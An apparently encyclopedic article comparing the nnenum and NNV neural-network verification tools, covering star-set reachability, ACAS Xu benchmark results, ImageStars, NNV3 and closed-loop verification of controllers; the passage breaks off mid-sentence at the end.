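# nnenum and NNV: star-set verification of neural networks and its record in VNN-COMP

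## The verification problem and star sets, up to 2019

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. Two programs for doing this are nnenum, by Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, and NNV, a MATLAB toolbox from Taylor Johnson's VeriVITAL research group at Vanderbilt University. Both represent sets of network states as star sets, a format researchers first devised for physical systems governed by linear differential equations.

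A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier must either prove that no allowed input produces a forbidden output or find one that does, called a counterexample. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, adapted this problem from software checking, where engineers determine whether a program can reach a bad state from its starting states. A network's reachable set is the set of all outputs it can produce from the allowed inputs. The network is safe exactly when its reachable set contains no forbidden output.

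Activation functions make verification difficult. Each layer of a typical network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a nonlinear activation function to every entry, usually the ReLU, which turns y into max(0, y). Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be a single linear map, and solving one linear program (LP), the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints, would be enough to verify it or find a violation. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N linear pieces.

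A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be very hard. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved the problem NP-complete by building logical operations out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that combines enough of these expressions can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic, so we should not expect any verifier to be fast on every network.

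A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no. Many fast verifiers give up completeness by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If this larger set contains no forbidden outputs, neither does the reachable set. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because they may all lie outside the reachable set.

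### The ACAS Xu networks and Reluplex

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells the aircraft whether to turn. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics hardware, and then trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, angle and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, 300 in all, and five outputs, which score "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

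Before the networks, certification had involved 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the behavior on inputs in between uncertain. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties to prove instead. Property 1 requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not exceed 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. Property 2 covers the same inputs and requires only that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option. Properties 3 and 4 place the intruder straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and forbid the network to advise "clear of conflict". The other six each concern a single network and a particular region of inputs.

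Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for these networks, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for LPs. It allows a ReLU's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same neuron five times. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. In a test of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Among the general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three.

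The ten properties, which gave 171 pairs of a network and a property, took far longer. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5. The solved pairs took about 877,000 seconds in total, or roughly ten days, of which property 1 took four and a half. Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were to property 2, and Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The remaining one, to property 8, revealed a real inconsistency with the lookup table, which they planned to remove by retraining.

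They also noted that the algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors the rounding error but does not guarantee soundness. Star-set tools have the same weakness because of the LP solvers they call.

### Star sets before neural networks

Reluplex searches for one bad input at a time. The alternative is to compute the whole reachable set and check whether it includes any forbidden outputs. This requires a way to represent sets that still works after many layers.

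A star set in n dimensions has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and a list of linear constraints, C a ≤ d, on the weights a = (a₁, …, aₘ). It contains every point that one can reach from the centre with permitted weights:

Θ = { c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ : C a ≤ d }

The square with corners at (±1, ±1), for example, has its centre at (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints −1 ≤ a₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ a₂ ≤ 1. Any bounded convex polyhedron can be written this way, with the origin as the centre, the unit vectors as the basis and the polyhedron's own inequalities as the constraints on the weights.

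The idea comes from Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*. By the superposition principle, the effects of separate changes to a linear system's starting state add up. So n + 1 simulations, one from the centre and one from a displaced point for each of the n dimensions, are enough to find where a whole set of starting states ends up. Their example is a car with a constant acceleration of 2 that starts around position 3 and velocity 3. After two seconds, the centre has moved to position 13 and velocity 7. A car that started one unit further along is still one unit further along, and one that started one unit faster is now one unit faster and two units further along. These displacements are the new basis vectors, and the constraints on their weights are the same as at the start, whatever the shape of the initial set.

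Duggirala and Viswanathan allowed any condition on the weights, so a star could be a disc, but they allowed no more basis vectors than dimensions. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, allowed only linear constraints but let the number of basis vectors grow, because they needed extra ones for outside influences on the system. With linear constraints, an LP solver could check a star against an unsafe set and return a concrete counterexample. They used this version to analyse a system of 10,914 dimensions, about a hundred times more than existing tools could handle.

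*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) applied this definition to neural networks. The linear part of a layer transforms a set in the same way as a time step of a linear system, so existing star-set methods already handled it. The Vanderbilt group had to add a way to handle the ReLU.

### One small network, four answers

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). The property to prove is that z is always below 2.5, which is true because z ranges from 0 to 2.

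The input set is the square above. To push a star through the linear part of a layer, one replaces c by Wc + b and each vᵢ by Wvᵢ, and leaves the constraints alone. Here the centre stays at (0, 0) and the basis vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), so y₁ = a₁ + a₂ and y₂ = a₁ − a₂, with both weights still between −1 and 1. This step is the main advantage of stars over polyhedra written as inequalities, for which the same map takes a lot of computation. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of the field, makes the same comparison.

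Next come the ReLUs, one neuron at a time. Two LPs give the lowest and highest value that the neuron's input takes on the star. If the input is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing. If it is never positive, the output is zero. Here y₁ and y₂ both range from −2 to 2, so exact analysis has to split. It cuts the star in two by adding a constraint on the weights, a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0 for one part and a₁ + a₂ < 0 for the other, and in the negative part it sets the neuron's entry to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. Doing the same for y₂ leaves four stars:

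| Sign of y₁ | Sign of y₂ | Output z | Range of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2a₁ | 0 to 2 |
| positive | negative | a₁ + a₂ | 0 to 2 |
| negative | positive | a₁ − a₂ | 0 to 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The final check solves one LP per star to test whether any permitted weights give z ≥ 2.5. The star in the top row would need a₁ ≥ 1.25, but a₁ cannot exceed 1. The LPs for the other three stars are also infeasible, which proves the property. If the limit had been 1.5, the LP for the top row could have returned a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. No step redefines the weights, so applying these values to the original input star gives the counterexample x = (1, 0), where z is 2. Exact analysis recovers every counterexample this way.

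The drawback of the exact method is the number of stars it can produce. Each neuron that needs a split can double the number, and the doubling carries over from layer to layer, so Tran and colleagues give a worst case of 2^N stars for N neurons. For an ACAS Xu network that would be 2^300, a number with 91 digits. Actual counts are far lower because many neurons keep one sign over the whole input set, and more do so on each smaller piece. One ACAS Xu reachable set in the 2019 experiments had 421 stars. But the number still grows exponentially with the number of neurons that need splitting, and wide input sets or big networks have many. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), a paper that uses NNV, still describes the exact method as often infeasible for high-dimensional systems and very large networks.

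The way to avoid splitting is to accept some slack. For a neuron whose input y runs from l < 0 to u > 0, Tran and colleagues introduce a new weight for the output, call it r, and give it three constraints:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ y, r ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of r against y, these enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the bent line of the ReLU. The result is a single star regardless of the number of neurons, and each relaxed neuron adds one weight and three constraints. A star can take the extra weights because it may have more basis vectors than dimensions. In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so each output is at most y/2 + 1. Their sum is at most (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, so the relaxed star puts z between 0 and 3. That is too loose to prove z < 2.5. The LP reaches z = 3 at x = (1, 0), where the real network gives 2, so the verifier can only answer "unknown".

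A zonotope is a star in which each weight has only its own lower and upper bounds. It can't represent the triangle, whose sides tie several weights together, so it uses a parallelogram, here y/2 ≤ r ≤ y/2 + 1. The sum then lies between x₁ and x₁ + 2, so z ranges from −1 to 3, although a sum of two ReLUs can't be negative. Plain intervals treat the neurons as unrelated and let each output range from 0 to 2, which gives a looser upper bound, with z between 0 and 4. In fact z can't reach 4, because y₁ and y₂ would both have to equal 2, and their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2.

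So only exact analysis proves this property. With a limit of 3.5, the relaxed star and the zonotope would have been enough, and on a sizable network they would have needed much less computation.

### The 2019 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested both star methods on 17 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with a property, with one pairing for property 1, five for property 2 and eleven for property 3. They used an Amazon cloud machine with 96 cores and 384 gigabytes of memory, and gave 90 cores to the exact star and polyhedron methods and one core to each over-approximation. They also tested the abstract domain used by the tool DeepPoly, which uses a triangle too but keeps only one of its two lower constraints.

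| Method | Cores | Proved, of 17 | Seconds per solved pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 42 to 5,986 |
| Polyhedra, exact | 90 | 10 | 233 to 2,759 |
| Star, exact | 90 | 17 | 6 to 1,481 |
| Star, relaxed | 1 | 14 | 5.5 to 14 |
| Abstract domain | 1 | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 |
| Zonotope | 1 | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

The comparison with polyhedra is the clearest evidence for star sets, because both methods compute the same exact set on the same number of cores. The star method was on average more than 70 times faster than the polyhedron method, which hit its one-hour limit on seven pairs.

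The average speed-up of about 19 times over Reluplex deserves more caution, partly because Reluplex does not run in parallel. For property 3 on one network, the exact star method took 790 seconds on one core, while Reluplex took 653. The star method took 80 seconds on ten cores and 31 on ninety. Its advantage there came from parallelism, which suits it because each star can be processed separately. The figure of 19 is also an average of the ratios for individual pairs. Over all 17 pairs together, Reluplex took a little over four hours and the exact star method took 33 minutes, a speed-up of about eight times. Property 1 accounted for three quarters of those 33 minutes.

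The relaxed star finished all 17 pairs in under two minutes on one core, on average 118 times faster than Reluplex, and proved 14 of them. Its three failures were all on property 2, where its over-approximation was too large to exclude a violation that exact analysis ruled out. The zonotope and the abstract domain proved nothing on property 2. Tran and colleagues had rewritten both of those methods inside NNV, so their running times may differ from those of the original tools. The zonotope is fast because a neuron's bounds can be read directly off it, whereas the other two methods, as NNV implements them, solve LPs at every layer, and the LPs grow as constraints accumulate. Tran, Pal and colleagues, including Bak, later added a zonotope pre-filter to the star method. *Verification of Piecewise Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the combined method ran 20 to 1,400 times faster than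 Reluplex.

Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks they tried, but Tran and colleagues list four of the same 36 as safe. Tran and colleagues' table gives one verdict for all the exact methods, including Reluplex, so the two groups most likely did not encode the same property. This does not invalidate the speed comparison, but the later verdicts on property 2 are not a replication of the earlier ones.

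All 17 pairs were safe, so Tran and colleagues made up a stricter variant of property 3, which one of the networks violates, to test how the method handles violations. Of the 421 stars in that network's reachable set, 60 overlapped the forbidden region, and from these they computed the complete set of inputs that violate the property in about a second. They reused the reachable set they had computed for the original property, whereas Reluplex would have had to start again.

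They also tested networks that recognise handwritten digits, measuring how much every pixel of a 784-pixel image could change before the verifier could no longer guarantee the same answer. On a network of 140 neurons, the exact method guaranteed the same answer for changes of up to 0.0058 (on normalised pixel values) before it ran out of memory, compared with 0.0048 for the relaxed star and 0.0046 for the zonotope and the abstract domain. The exact method timed out after an hour on a network of 250 neurons, which is fewer than an ACAS Xu network has, and on the three larger networks. The relaxed star still gave the best guarantee on the networks with several hidden layers, and all three over-approximations tied on those with a single hidden layer. Bak set out to make the exact analysis faster with nnenum.

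## How nnenum and NNV diverged, from 2020

nnenum and NNV share their origins. Bak, Johnson and Hoang-Dung Tran, the lead author of the 2019 star-set paper, are co-authors of three papers from a single conference in July 2020. One describes the exact algorithm in nnenum, one extends star sets to image networks, and one is the first paper on NNV as a tool, from VeriVITAL. After that the two programs developed in different directions. Bak kept to ReLU networks and worked on speed, while the Vanderbilt group adapted NNV to more and more kinds of network.

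### Following one path at a time

The exact star method of 2019 takes every star through one layer before it starts on the next. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, kept the same sets but changed the order of the work. nnenum follows one star all the way through the network:

1. Take a star from a waiting list, which at first holds only the input set.
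2. Apply the next layer's weights and biases to it.
3. Go through the layer's neurons. If a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, split the star there, put one half on the waiting list and continue with the other.
4. After the last layer, check whether the star contains a forbidden output. If it does, stop and report a violation. If not, go back to step 1. When the list is empty, the network is safe.

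Each star that reaches the end of the network represents one path, or one combination of active and inactive neurons. The order in which the program checks paths hardly matters on a safe network, because it has to check them all, but on an unsafe network it can stop at the first unsafe star, which often turns up early.

Bak and colleagues measured the effect on properties 1 to 4 of all 45 ACAS Xu networks, a total of 180 instances, with a ten-minute limit for each on a laptop. The layer-by-layer order solved 90 instances and the new order solved about 120. All of the additional instances solved were violations of property 2.

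The waiting list also makes the work easy to share among processor cores. Each core keeps its own list, and when a core runs out of stars, the others put some of theirs into a shared queue. One instance of property 2, with 484,555 paths, took 655 seconds on a single laptop core and about 15 seconds on a 48-core server.

### Fewer linear programs

Bak (2020) explained in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that the first bottleneck was unnecessary copying, and that once this was removed, solving LPs took most of the running time. The program solves them to find out whether a neuron's input can change sign. The simplest version copies the star twice, restricts each copy to one side of zero and tests whether anything is left in it. Computing the input's minimum and maximum on the original star avoids the copies.

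Most of the other optimisations settle the sign with fewer LPs, or with none:

- **A concrete point.** nnenum carries one actual point of each star through the network. If that point gives the neuron a positive input, the only open question is whether the input can also be negative, and one LP answers it.
- **A zonotope around the star.** When every weight lies between −1 and 1, a neuron's bounds are its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its basis entries. If both bounds have the same sign, no LP is necessary.
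- **A whole layer at once.** If a neuron cannot change sign on a star, it cannot do so on any piece of that star either. Checking the whole layer before the first split therefore saves repeating the check on every piece.
- **Contraction.** A zonotope cannot take in the constraints that splits add, so it still contains the star but fits it less and less well. nnenum compensates by narrowing the bounds on the individual weights where it can.

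The small network from the previous section shows why contraction can require considering several constraints together. Its weights a₁ and a₂ start between −1 and 1. The constraint a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0 cuts off half the square of possible values but leaves both ranges unchanged, because a₁ can still be −1 when a₂ is 1. The constraint a₁ − a₂ ≥ 0 alone also leaves both ranges unchanged, but the two constraints together force a₁ to be at least 0. Bak and colleagues tried two versions of contraction. One solves LPs over all the constraints and would find this bound. The other looks only at the newest constraint and needs simple arithmetic. The simple version was faster overall on ACAS Xu.

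The next table gives running times in seconds for three of the 180 instances, with each row adding one change to the row above.

| Version | Property 3, network 3-2 (safe) | Property 1, network 1-1 (safe) | Property 2, network 1-2 (violated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 578 | over 600 | over 600 |
| One path at a time | 537 | over 600 | 58 |
| Minimum and maximum, no copies | 226 | 399 | 24 |
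| Concrete point | 117 | 166 | 11 |
| Zonotope | 53 | 159 | 12 |
| Whole layer at once | 40 | 129 | 9 |
| Simple contraction | 36 | 50 | 4 |
| 12 threads | 8 | 10 | 1 |

The zonotope halved the time for property 3 but barely reduced it for the other two properties, presumably because it had become too loose to rule out many sign changes. Contraction helped most on those two. With every change except multithreading, nnenum solved 166 of the 180 instances, and all 14 failures were on property 1. With 12 threads it solved all 180, the slowest in 408 seconds.

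### How it compared with other tools

NNV's exact mode solved the 90 instances of properties 3 and 4 within ten minutes and none of the other 90. The clearest comparison is on property 9, which concerns a single network. Both programs explored the same 338,600 paths, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88, so the more than 140-fold difference came from how they processed those paths. nnenum was also faster than two tools that use over-approximation, ERAN (318 seconds) and Neurify (393 seconds). Bak and colleagues point out that anyone who had tested only NNV would have concluded that path enumeration is slower than over-approximation on this property.

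Neurify was the strongest rival overall. It computes interval-based over-approximations and splits them where they are too loose. It failed on seven instances of property 2, all of which nnenum solved. On properties 2 to 4, nnenum was generally faster when an instance took more than about two seconds. But Neurify was much better on property 1, where it took at most 47 seconds per instance, and it was faster on five of the seven instances from properties 5 to 10.

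The gap on property 1 arises because path enumeration checks every path, however far the outputs are from the forbidden region. The property forbids a score above 1,500, and on network 1-1 the score never reaches 1, so a very crude over-approximation is enough to prove the property holds there.

Bak and colleagues also acknowledged that they might have overfitted their optimisations to ACAS Xu, the only benchmark they reported. They had run nnenum on larger image networks too, where it succeeded if the changes to the image were small enough. They thought path enumeration was the wrong approach for those networks and expected over-approximation with refinement to work best.

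### Splitting only where the approximation fails

Bak then combined the two approaches in "execution-guided overapproximation", which he described in a 2020 paper listed in the references of *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). Before splitting a set, the program tries to prove the property using a fast over-approximation of the rest of the network. If the proof succeeds, the program is done with that set. Otherwise, it splits the set at one neuron and tries again on each half.

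In the small example, the task is to prove that z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) stays below 2.5, where y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Over-approximating the whole input set only gives z ≤ 3, so the program has to split, for example on y₁.

Where y₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero, so z = ReLU(y₂). The triangle from the previous section gives ReLU(y₂) ≤ y₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This proves the property for this half without splitting on y₂, and a zonotope would have been enough.

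Where y₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU passes y₁ through unchanged. The bound is now y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at x = (1, 1), where the real output is 2. So this half needs a second split, on the sign of y₂. Where y₂ ≥ 0, z equals 2x₁, and where y₂ ≤ 0, it equals x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2, which completes the proof.

The proof ends with three sets, while full enumeration needs four. In a network with hundreds of neurons, the program can avoid thousands of paths for each set it proves early.

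Over-approximation errors build up. A loose bound on one neuron widens the possible inputs of later neurons, so more of them seem to need approximating, which loosens the bounds further. Bak's paper *nnenum* (2021) reports that applying textbook refinement directly to neural networks makes verification slower for this reason. Speed therefore depends heavily on which approximation the program tries and when. nnenum uses several levels of approximation, which Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, list as three types of zonotope and the star with triangles. The method remains complete because in the worst case it splits every undecided neuron and becomes exact enumeration again. It can also run standard adversarial attacks during the search to find violations sooner.

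According to Bak's documentation for nnenum, the 2020 competition version verified every ACAS Xu instance in under ten seconds. The exact version had needed up to 408 seconds with 12 threads. The hardware may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain a 40-fold speedup.

### NNV's menu of methods

NNV lets the user choose the method. Its exact mode still enumerates stars. Its approx-star mode is the relaxed star from the 2019 experiments, which uses a triangle for each undecided neuron. Both modes can use a zonotope as a pre-filter to avoid solving some LPs, as nnenum does.

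A faster variant, relax-star, also skips some of the remaining LPs and uses quick estimates of the bounds instead. The user sets the percentage to skip, from 0 to 100, and a rule for choosing which neurons still get an LP. One rule uses the area of the triangle.

*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu. Property 3 holds on 42 of the 45 networks. The exact mode proved all 42, approx-star proved 29, and relax-star proved 8 when it skipped a quarter of the LPs and 2 when it skipped half. Skipping a quarter reduced the reported time only from 0.64 to 0.62 seconds. Results on property 4 were similar, so relax-star is a poor choice for networks this small. The Vanderbilt group designed it for networks that label every pixel of an image, which require far more LPs.

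For competitions, the group runs the methods in sequence. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the usual order: a search for counterexamples by simulation, then relax-star, then approx-star with the zonotope pre-filter, then the exact mode where possible. This resembles nnenum's refinement, but when an approximation fails, NNV repeats the analysis from the input set with a more precise method, whereas nnenum refines only the part that failed. On the small example, NNV would go from a failed approximation to computing all four stars.

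### ImageStars

Convolutional networks, the usual kind of network for images, apply small filters across the whole picture. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapted star sets to these networks by making the centre and the basis vectors images. If one pixel of a 4 × 4 grey image may change by up to 2 in either direction, the centre is the original image. The only basis image is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and its weight α lies between −2 and 2.

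A convolution is linear apart from its bias, so the program applies the full convolution to the centre image, applies it without the bias to each basis image, and leaves the constraints unchanged. It handles average pooling and batch normalisation in much the same way.

Max pooling is harder, because it keeps only the largest pixel of each small region, and which pixel is largest can depend on the weights. In the paper's example, a region contains the values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0. The largest is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 otherwise. The exact method splits the set at α = −1. The approximate method introduces a new weight β for the result, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

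Even finding which pixels could be the largest is slow. Tran and colleagues estimate that computing exact ranges for every pixel of one 224 × 224 × 32 layer would take about ten hours at a hundredth of a second per LP. They first use the ranges of the weights to rule out most candidates, then solve LPs only for the rest.

NNV used this method to verify the robustness of VGG16 and VGG19, two well-known image classifiers, on small sets of images that Tran and colleagues derived from adversarial attacks. VGG16 has more than ten million neurons, so the result shows that a network's size alone does not prevent verification with star sets. The size of the input sets matters just as much, because small sets leave few neurons undecided.

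More recently, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested changes to whole images, using 25 images of handwritten digits and a small residual network, one with connections that skip layers. Using relax-star with half the LPs skipped, NNV proved that the classification of all 25 stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 8/255 of its range. The reported time rose from 6.1 seconds for changes of 1/255 to 34.9 seconds for 8/255. This was not a hard test, since MathWorks' own verification library for MATLAB proved the same 25 in about 10 seconds at every size of change.

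### From NNV 2.0 to NNV3

NNV 2.0 added support for three kinds of model in 2023: recurrent networks, which process a sequence and carry an internal state from one step to the next; segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel; and neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which replace some layers with a differential equation solved over time. For recurrent networks, NNV builds the set for each new state from the previous one, whereas other methods often unroll the sequence into one long feedforward network. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the exact version of NNV's method was 10 times faster than earlier methods, and the approximate version 100 to 5,000 times faster.

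NNV3 followed in 2026. Its new set types all keep the centre, basis and linear constraints of a star and change only what the basis represents:

- VolumeStar uses whole videos or three-dimensional scans. On a classifier for four-frame digit videos, it proved robustness for 7 of 10 videos, in about 36 seconds per video on average. The other three stayed undecided.
- GraphStar covers networks that work on graphs, such as models of a power grid, and allows uncertainty in both the nodes and the connections.
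- ModelStar makes the network's own weights uncertain, for instance because a device stores them with fewer digits.

Unlike the others, ModelStar handles uncertainty in a network's weights. A layer's output is linear in its weights when the input is fixed, so a star can represent the uncertainty exactly. If the input is also uncertain, the output contains products of unknown weights and inputs, which NNV has to over-approximate. Tumlin and colleagues tested a digit classifier in which the weights of one layer could be off by 0.2 percent of that layer's range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. ModelStar proved 69 of 100 images safe, while an earlier method, Certificated-Robust, proved 13.

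NNV3 also checks fairness. On census data, it proved for 87 to 89 percent of the people tested that changing a sensitive attribute alone would not change the prediction. When other features could also vary by 0.1, the share fell to between 22 and 27 percent. For networks too large for any of these proofs, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode based on sampling.

Tumlin and colleagues describe most of these tests as demonstrations that the methods work, and concede that specialised tools may beat NNV on particular benchmarks. They also say that NNV3 does not yet handle attention, the central mechanism in transformers, although VeriVITAL's website lists vision transformers among the supported networks.

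### The two tools in 2026

nnenum has changed less. For 2026 its developers reduced the memory it needs for convolutions and added some support for residual connections, as Ladner and colleagues record.

| | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python 3 | MATLAB |
| Licences | None required; Gurobi optional | MATLAB |
| Networks | ReLU networks, including convolutional ones and some with residual connections | Feedforward, convolutional, recurrent, segmentation, graph and video networks, neural ODEs, control systems |
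| Completeness | Complete for the ReLU networks it supports | Complete only in exact mode |
| Hardware | CPU | CPU; GPU for the probabilistic mode only |

The licence is a bigger obstacle than the table shows. According to its installation instructions, VeriVITAL's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification* needs nine additional MATLAB toolboxes, whereas nnenum runs entirely on free software.

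nnenum remains much faster than NNV at exact analysis. Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV3's exact mode on 20 instances each of ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4, with a limit of 900 seconds, and it timed out on 17 of the 40. The timeouts may reflect the set-up more than the method, since NNV 2.0 finished all 90 instances of these properties on eight cores in 2023. But nnenum's exact mode solved the same 90 on a six-core laptop in 2020, in at most 12 seconds each.

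## Collision avoidance and other control loops, 2020 to 2026

The ACAS Xu properties above each concern a single decision. A network can satisfy properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, and still advise a turn that is too weak, or switch between left and right until the aircraft collide. Safety depends on how the aircraft moves and on what the network advises next. Closed-loop verification therefore covers the network together with the system it steers, called the plant, over a period of time, whereas open-loop verification covers only the network.

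### One cycle of the loop

A controller network usually makes a new decision at fixed intervals, called the control period. A closed-loop tool repeats the same cycle for each one:

1. Take the set of all states the plant can be in.
2. Convert these states into network inputs and compute the set of possible outputs.
3. Move the plant forward by one control period under those outputs, which gives a new set of states.
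4. Check the new set for unsafe states. If there are none, return to step 1 with this set.

Fifty cycles without an unsafe state prove safety for fifty control periods, and for no longer.

Each cycle starts from the result of the last one, so any overestimate of the range carries over and can grow. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the network outputs u = −x/2, and the plant adds u to x. Then x halves in every cycle. But a tool that stores only the two ranges, −1 to 1 for x and −0.5 to 0.5 for u, loses the fact that x and u have opposite signs, and computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the sum. After ten cycles its range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

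A star avoids this error by expressing x and u with the same weight. If x = a, then u = −a/2 and x + u = a/2. VeriVITAL says these shared weights are why star sets avoid the rapid error growth of its earlier polyhedron method.

Error growth is still a problem for verification tools, especially when decisions are frequent. In the CartPole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and makes a decision every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 cycles. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, suggest that this frequency is why most tools fail on it. CORA was the only tool that succeeded, and it first had to shrink the set of starting states to 40 percent of its width in every dimension.

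How NNV carries out step 3 depends on the plant. For a linear, discrete-time plant, step 3 is one more matrix multiplication, so NNV can keep the whole analysis in star sets. With a ReLU controller, it can compute the exact reachable set, but the network splits stars in every cycle, so their number grows quickly. NNV's faster mode replaces all the stars after each time step with their interval hull, the smallest box that contains them. This leaves a single set but loses the dependencies between state variables, so some of the over-approximation returns.

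For nonlinear plants, NNV uses CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that encloses the plant's possible trajectories in zonotopes. The result is always an over-approximation.

### Adaptive cruise control

VeriVITAL's main example of a control loop in 2020 was a car following another car. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons sets the following car's acceleration. This car starts 59 to 62 metres behind the lead car, at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, when the lead driver brakes hard. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay at or above 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. This minimum is about 52 metres at the start, which leaves six to ten metres to spare.

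With a linear model of the cars, the result depended on the front car's initial speed. NNV proved the system safe for speeds from 27 to 30 metres per second, taking about ten seconds for each band of one metre per second. It found violations in all three bands from 24 to 27 metres per second, taking 18 to 19 seconds per band. Whenever the over-approximation included unsafe states, NNV ran 1,000 random simulations to look for a real violation.

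VeriVITAL then added a small friction term, which made the model nonlinear. With this change, NNV found violations in all six bands, and the analysis took 23 times longer on average. Both tests used the same network, so no open-loop check could have distinguished the two cases.

VeriVITAL called this result surprising and attributed it to the network having been trained to control the linear model. That may not be the full explanation. At 30 metres per second, the friction term changes a car's acceleration by only about 0.05 metres per second squared. This shifts the car's position by roughly half a metre over five seconds, and the friction slows both cars. Either the proofs on the linear model held by a very thin margin, or another difference between the two set-ups contributed.

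### ACAS Xu in closed loop

In ACAS Xu, the advisory with the lowest score sets the turn rate for the next period (1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one) and selects the network used for the next decision. The lowest-scoring advisory can differ within a set of states, for example a weak left turn for some and no turn for others, so the tool has to follow both possibilities.

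In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues calculate how quickly these possibilities multiply. In their example, every set allows two advisories. At the tenth step, a tool that combines every set with every advisory has 781,250 sets to process, while a tool that records which advisory belongs to which set has 512.

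The study, which Bak co-wrote, ran both nnenum and NNV on ten encounters. The two aircraft fly at the same altitude, so it uses only five of the 45 networks. Both keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the network makes a decision every two seconds. The aircraft can start anywhere in a box 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long, and the two must never come within 500 feet of each other. In nine encounters the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules separate opposing traffic by altitude. The tenth is a head-on approach from 120,000 feet away.

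Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not state a total time horizon. In eight of the encounters, based on the positions and speeds they list, the aircraft would collide after 100 seconds, or fifty decisions, if neither turned. The other two encounters develop over several minutes.

Both tools proved all ten encounters safe. nnenum needed 172 seconds per encounter on average, and NNV needed 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. That makes nnenum roughly 800 times faster, although the paper's conclusion puts the difference at about four orders of magnitude.

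Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give two main reasons for the gap:

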